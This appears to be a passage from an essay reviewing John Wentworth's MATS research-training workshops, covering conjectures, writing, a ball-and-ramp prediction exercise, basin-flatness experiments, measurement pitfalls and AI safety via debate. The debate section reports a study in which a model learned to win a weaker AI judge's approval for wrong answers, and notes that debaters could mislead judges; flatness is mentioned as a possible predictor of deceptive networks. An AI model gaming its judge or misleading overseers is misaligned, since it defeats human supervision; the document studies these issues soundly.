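In the formal version, X is the state of the world and P′ gives the probability of each state when the party succeeds. The score is therefore high for actions that tend to lead to the sort of world in which the party happens. If anything is still vague, the pair returns to the first step. When they wiggle the example, they might notice that the host can move the party to another night as long as all ten invitations change together, so a formal claim that mentioned a particular night would be narrower than necessary.

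The facilitator asks these questions but leaves the speaker to answer them. The facilitator may interrupt or ask for another example. Wentworth thinks the steps could probably be improved and encourages people to experiment with them.

The autumn cohort had to choose a statement about a high-level concept such as boundaries, then prove it using a formal definition. RohanS was excited by the task but couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, and used one that didn't really make sense. RohanS thought finding a good conjecture was an interesting challenge in itself.

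In a comment under RohanS's post, Wentworth called the conjecture workshop the only one he had run badly, rather than just too fast. He had run conjecture workshops before, but with people selected differently, and this cohort needed very different help. A conjecture usually has one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them. Many of the scholars had made an intuitive concept precise without conjecturing what followed from it, so they had nothing to prove.

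Suppose someone defines the boundary of a sealed room as the channel that carries every outside influence on the people inside. This definition alone gives us nothing to prove yet. Now assume that the channel is an intercom that delivers exactly one yes-or-no signal each minute. After ten minutes, the people inside have received one of 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences of signals, so the signals let them tell apart at most 1,024 possible situations outside. This limit is derived from two assumed properties, the definition and the intercom's signal rate.

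Wentworth's party example has the same structure, although he doesn't say so in his instructions. The assumption is that the host steers ten people into one room, and the conclusion is that many of the host's actions must have scored highly. A group that copied only his fourth step could easily end up with a formula for "pointing in the same direction" but no claim about when actions must do so. The earlier workshops in theory week had also concentrated on definitions and examples, which may have made it easier to stop at the formula.

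### Whether every concept has a right definition

Wentworth argues in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* that finding the right way to operationalise a concept should usually be the main focus of a project. A commenter, Adam, objected that there isn't always a right way. Researchers can also become attached to a neat definition and stop seeing the parts of the phenomenon it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when no right definition exists, the concepts are usually "fundamentally confused in the first place".

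Another commenter accepted that a formal account of agency is probably possible, but wanted people to be free to ask why to expect a simple one in a given field. This is fair because Wentworth's reply is hard to test. If a concept resists definition for years, he can say it was confused, while a critic can attribute the same failure to the concept never having had a neat definition to find.

In a similar argument about True Names between other LessWrong users, one asked what the True Name of a crab would be, and pointed out that physicists had a complete theory of the forces behind protein folding long before anyone could predict how proteins fold. Another replied that the crab question was probably a bad one, but that heat and motion also looked like messy collections of facts until people had theories of them.

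Even mutual information, Wentworth's best example, isn't right for every purpose. A strong cryptographic function can scramble two related numbers so that they still share a lot of information, but nobody has enough computing power to extract it. Wentworth is right that zero mutual information guarantees that nothing leaks, but finding out what a real eavesdropper could learn requires a definition that takes computing power into account. The last part of the boundaries exercise helps here because asking what would go wrong makes people specify what they want the definition for.

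### Writing for someone else

The habits that help a researcher make a claim precise also help in explaining it to other people. Scholars practised explaining in writing week, which came before theory week in the autumn. Each scholar chose a mathematical concept slightly out of reach. Wentworth advised them to pick one where they knew what all the individual words meant but didn't yet grasp the whole idea. They had the rest of the week to understand it and write a distillation, with a first draft due on Wednesday.

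RohanS had never deliberately looked for topics of this kind before, but thought the prompt was very good and quickly came up with several exciting ones. RohanS chose transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but spent most of the time learning about them and didn't finish the piece.

On Wednesday the scholars exchanged drafts to check what their readers were picturing. If a writer explaining Brouwer's theorem pictures a rotating disk but the reader pictures a ring, the draft hasn't made clear that the shape has no hole.

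The next workshop was on how to open a post. According to Wentworth's summer instructions, the first few sentences should give readers a concrete picture of the subject and show why it is interesting. Writers draft several openings, swap them with a partner and revise. In another of his summer workshops, an editor reads a draft and asks for a concrete example before every abstract idea, from the overall structure down to single sentences. Wentworth says this is probably the most valuable writing tool he uses, but admits he often neglects it, including in the post that recommends it.

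He also set an optional exercise on great papers. Scholars read Claude Shannon's paper introducing information theory, Alan Turing's on how patterns form in living things, or one of Albert Einstein's from 1905. They took notes on how the writing helped readers understand, rather than on the content, and compared it with modern papers and their own work. Wentworth reasoned that papers on such complicated subjects must have been very well written to reach so many people. But the discoveries were important enough that people might have put up with mediocre prose.

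One commenter had already tried the exercise in the Distillation for Alignment Practicum, a course in which participants develop a theory of good distillation and test it by writing a distillation. The commenter didn't find it very useful. The Einstein paper seemed reasonably clear, but the only techniques they found in it were obvious, such as keeping to one idea per paragraph and defining the symbols in equations. The commenter suggested looking for better-written papers, and wondered whether textbooks, videos and casual writing explain ideas better than papers do.

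## Checking ideas against evidence

An idea can be precise and well explained and still be wrong. Several of Wentworth's workshops therefore had scholars check their thinking against real things, starting with a metal ball on a toy ramp.

### The ball and the cup

Wentworth puts a curved Hot Wheels track on a table so that a ball released at the top rolls down and flies off the edge. Groups of two or three decide where on the floor to put a cup to catch it. They can ask for any measurement and test parts of the run, such as by rolling the ball down the track and stopping it at the bottom. In the autumn, the aim was to catch the ball in as few tries as possible, ideally one. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), which Wentworth co-wrote, describes a stricter version that allows only one full run. This limit is a metaphor for working on advanced AI, where running a full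 test might cause a disaster.

The post tells the story of two fictional participants. Alison, whose result Wentworth calls roughly the median, starts with a textbook calculation. If all the energy from the ball's descent goes into forward motion, its speed on leaving the track is

v = √(2gh)

where h is the height it has dropped and g is 9.8 m/s². She gets 3.4 m/s, which corresponds to a drop of about 59 cm, and predicts that the ball will land 0.8 m from the track. It would therefore spend about 0.235 seconds in the air.

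Then she remembers that a rolling ball also spins. If a solid ball of mass m rolls without slipping, its forward motion has energy ½mv² and its spin has ⅕mv², so spin takes 2/7 of the total, or 29%. That leaves 5/7 of the energy for forward motion, so the speed falls by about 15%, to 2.9 m/s, and the predicted distance falls to about 0.68 m. A commenter who had studied physics at university had expected spin to take less than about 5% of the energy.

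The corrected prediction still misses. The track bends under the ball, but the textbook formula assumes it is rigid. Alison saw it bend when she asked Wentworth to poke it, but decided the effect was too hard to calculate and probably small. The post does not establish whether bending is the main source of the error.

Robert, the other participant, films the ball rolling down the track and works out its final speed from how far it moves between frames. At 30 frames a second, for example, a ball that moves 9 cm per frame is travelling at 2.7 m/s and will land about 0.64 m away. The measured speed already includes the effects of bending, friction and spin, so he doesn't need to know them separately. He also films a falling ball to check that the standard equations describe its flight, and repeats the speed measurement to see whether it is consistent. His ball hits the back of the cup and knocks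 it over, which counts as a success.

Wentworth puts the real success rate at about 5 to 15%, and says that about half of the successes are luck. One person, for example, forgot a factor of two in the simplest calculation and happened to get the right answer for that day's ramp. About half of the people who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but Wentworth remembered only about four cases, and two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The stronger evidence for the method is that the ball consistently lands in the same place and its flight depends on the ramp only through its exit velocity. Even so, one group that had measured the speed spoiled its answer by averaging its measurement with the textbook speed, as a compromise between two members.

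One participant got the ball into the cup without using video. They watched a partial run, noticed the track flexing, included spin in the calculation, and moved the cup 10 to 15% closer on instinct.

### Objections to the exercise

Several commenters thought measuring the exit speed avoided the hard part. One had thought of it immediately but assumed it was too close to a full run. Another compared it to letting an AI improve itself explosively and cutting the power just before it starts killing people. Someone replied that the rules explicitly allow people to stop the ball at the bottom, and the post now states this more clearly.

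The complaint is awkward for Wentworth because he tells scholars not to look for ways around the hard parts of alignment. But a person who knows the ball's exit velocity can safely ignore how the track bends. Nobody has found a measurement that would make it equally safe to ignore how an AI works inside.

Another commenter thought the analogy with AI was weak because people are tempted to trust the textbook model of a ramp, but nobody believes they have a detailed model of what an advanced AI will do. In the commenter's view, those who aren't worried about AI usually assume there will be many chances to correct mistakes. The commenter suggested that a better exercise would let people think they had many tries until an avoidable disaster left them with only one try.

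Wentworth's main defence was a reply to someone who thought that even extensive laboratory tests would leave at least a 10% chance of missing on the day. He said people often see everyone around them fail at something and conclude that it can't be done, when it requires a rare set of skills. A careful person would also test the parts again in the room where the full run will happen. He mentioned that the Manhattan Project's bomb worked in its first full test. A commenter countered with the Castle Bravo test, in which a hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Wentworth's reply is a good answer to people who think first-time success is impossible, but it doesn't address the differences between the ramp and an AI.

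Some participants try to exploit the rules, which Wentworth allows only if it makes the experiment more interesting. He has refused to let people put the cup right at the end of the ramp, but he let one person replace the ball with a toy car, which landed in a hat worn by someone lying on the floor.

### Experiment week

The scholars' next experiment was much harder to picture. Before the second week, they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They also discussed posts by the researcher Vivek Hebbar, whose *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) provided the theory for the main task.

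Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. If we picture the loss as height, a trained network sits near the bottom of a basin. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the basin's shape. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the parameters can change, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means the basin is flat in that direction, at least close to the bottom.

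A small example is a model with two parameters, a and b, that outputs a + b and should output 2. Its loss is (a + b − 2)². All four entries of the Hessian are 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged.

Scholars could calculate the Hessian's eigenvalues or the singular values of the network's behavioural gradients. A behavioural gradient lists how much the output for one input changes when each parameter changes slightly. In the example it is (1, 1). The gradients for all the inputs form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values show how strongly the outputs respond to different combinations of parameter changes. If the loss is squared error and the network fits the data perfectly, the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are the squares of these singular values multiplied by a constant.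 In the example, the only singular value is √2 and the constant is 2, so the nonzero eigenvalue is 4.

Hebbar proposed that flat basins come from lost information. If a network discards the difference between two inputs at an early stage, their behavioural gradients become more alike, and more directions become flat. Some people think training tends to find flat basins because they are larger. If so, flatness might help predict what kind of network will come out of training, including whether it will be deceptive.

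The theory left much doubt about what the numbers meant. A commenter pointed out that redundant training data could make a basin flat without the network losing any information. Another commenter showed that the simple relationship between the Hessian and the behavioural gradients depends on the choice of loss and on having reached a minimum. Hebbar himself found that in very small networks, with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of flat directions didn't seem to predict which solution training would find.

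On the last day of the week, scholars tried to work out what they had measured by running many more experiments and plotting the results. RohanS and some others had already struggled with the main calculation, and didn't get far with this either. Wentworth later recommended two lectures from his *Applied Linear Algebra Lecture Series*. He recorded the series too late for the cohort but planned it partly around their confusions. One lecture explains how to work with huge matrices without writing out every entry, and the other covers common patterns in matrices and how to interpret them. He warns that he prepared little for the lectures and that they contain errors.

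### Estimating shapes and running times

Wentworth also set an optional exercise for anyone who had trouble following the code. Scholars go through their program without running it and write down the shape of each variable, such as a single number or a 100 by 1,000 matrix, then run it to check. Next, they estimate how long each part will take to run, aiming to be within a factor of ten, and check that too. They can assume an ordinary processor does 1 to 10 billion operations a second.

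The following figures are an illustration and don't come from Wentworth's instructions. A network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of an MNIST image), 50 hidden units and ten outputs has 39,760 parameters, or roughly 40,000. Its Hessian has about 40,000², or 1.6 billion, entries. Finding all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors takes very roughly 40,000³ operations, or about 6 × 10¹³, and would take 2 to 18 hours.

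The behavioural gradients for 100 images are much easier to handle. With ten outputs per image, they form a 40,000 by 1,000 matrix. Finding its singular values requires roughly 40,000 × 1,000², or 4 × 10¹⁰, operations, which would take 4 to 40 seconds. Someone who made these estimates first would know which calculation could fit into a one-hour workshop.

Wentworth says he usually keeps track of shapes and running times in his head when he writes numerical code. He finds the exercise fairly fun because the program gives the answer almost immediately.

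### What an experiment really measures

Between the two days of calculation, the scholars read Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022). It begins with a startup where he worked as a data scientist, which tested changes to its sign-up pages by showing different versions to different users. Wentworth later found from the server logs that slow loading during busy periods affected sign-ups far more than any design change. For instance, the results of swapping two screens had seemed to show which content users cared about, but the swap had actually changed when users met the delay. He says he made up the exact figures in the story because he couldn't remember the real ones.

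He draws two laws from such cases. The first is the title of the post, and the second is that people who measure enough different things might find out what they are really measuring. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story that illustrates both. A researcher wanted to teach rats to enter the third door from wherever they started, but they kept going to the door where the food had been. He repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the room. They still found the door. Eventually he discovered that they were using the sound of the floor to tell where they were, and he stopped them by setting the corridor in sand.

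In the workshop, scholars read the abstracts of papers about experiments and suggested what the researchers might have measured other than what they intended. The aim was to get better at predicting such problems, whether or not a particular paper was flawed. Wentworth's example is a study of 17 young poison frogs, which found that activity levels were similar within families and suggested that genes might be partly responsible. He guessed from the abstract that family members had also grown up near one another. The methods section supported this, because frog fathers carry their tadpoles to small pools of water. The abstract had mentioned a common environment as well as genes, but the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

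Wentworth particularly dislikes experiments designed to answer a yes-or-no question, because the answer provides at most one bit of information, and almost none about the question if the researchers have misunderstood what they are measuring. He adds that people who understand a system well enough to be sure what they are measuring can usually predict the result.

This goes too far, because researchers can know exactly how to count the deaths in a drug trial without knowing whether the drug works. The startup's tests could also correctly show that swapping two screens increased sign-ups, even though the staff were wrong about why. A yes-or-no experiment is often enough to choose between two options. Wentworth's criticism is stronger when the aim is to understand a system, as it usually is in the research he teaches.

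A reviewer of the post pointed out that measuring more things has a drawback, because some of them will be correlated by chance. With 20 independent comparisons, no real effects, and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers can guard against this by looking widely for ideas and then testing the interesting ones on new data.

In the summer, Wentworth taught a related exercise called fast experiment design. *MATS Models* describes how groups take a concept or argument and find a quick way of looking at the system that would make it obvious whether the idea is true, false or confused. For example, the largest singular values of a matrix in a neural network can show whether information passes through a one-dimensional bottleneck, and may also reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. To tell whether they had found a good way of looking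 or just another yes-or-no question, groups relied heavily on Wentworth's feedback, which readers who try the exercise alone won't have.

Wentworth expects new instruments to speed up science more than individual experiments do. His example is the history of vaccines. Edward Jenner's trial led to a single vaccine, and almost a century passed before Louis Pasteur's work with microscopes led to several more in quick succession. In the fifth week, scholars brainstormed measuring tools for alignment, however futuristic, then chose one and specified its inputs, its outputs and how they might build it. RohanS came up with little of interest and would have liked more historical examples first.

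### Evidence that already exists

Experiments can be expensive, and the world already contains a lot of evidence. In another week 5 exercise, scholars chose an alignment strategy, looked for its closest real-world equivalent and asked what the equivalent suggested about the strategy. The summer version also covered theories. People asked what they would expect to see in everyday life if a theory were true, thought of cases alone and then discussed them in a group.

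*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* uses AI safety via debate as its example. In this proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. This is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Wentworth compared debate to a jury trial and thought it a pretty bad sign that juries are far from perfect at finding the truth. RohanS was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it.

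According to *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a summary of a conversation with Wentworth, debate is safe only if the best strategy for very skilled debaters is to make valid arguments for true conclusions. Trials offer some evidence on whether this holds, because lawyers are skilled and have strong reasons to win. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* adds that courts, unlike election debates, place many limits on what the two sides can do and are more concerned with finding the truth.

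But it is hard to find out how often juries are wrong. Because nobody may know the correct verdict, Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, estimates accuracy by comparing juries' verdicts with judges' opinions of the same cases. The two agree only modestly. Suppose they disagree on whether to convict in 20 cases out of 100. One of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The comparison doesn't show which made more mistakes, and they may both be wrong in some cases where they agree.

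Juries can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with debate, such as missing evidence or one side having a much better lawyer. Two copies of the same AI would at least be evenly matched. It would be more useful to compare a jury that hears both sides with one that hears only one, but the record of ordinary trials can't provide that comparison.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with AI debaters. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

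The results also bear on juries more directly. When the researchers combined individual answers into group votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups, much as jurors do, which barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate after reading a debate.

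Wentworth was right to doubt that debate would make people reliable judges, since 57.6% is not much better than chance. But on these questions, judges did better after hearing two sides and not after hearing only one, so an imperfect record is a poor reason to reject debate without looking at the alternatives. The experiment used short factual questions and debaters who hadn't trained to win. Such training might make debaters better at finding each other's mistakes, or at misleading the judge.

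Trials are also least informative about training, because developers could use the judge's decisions to train the AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic that argued against each solution greatly reduced this, but only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote so much that the judge almost always sided with it.

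RohanS thought the exercise was promising, but found that some alignment proposals had no good real-world equivalent and that there was very little to learn from a poor equivalent.
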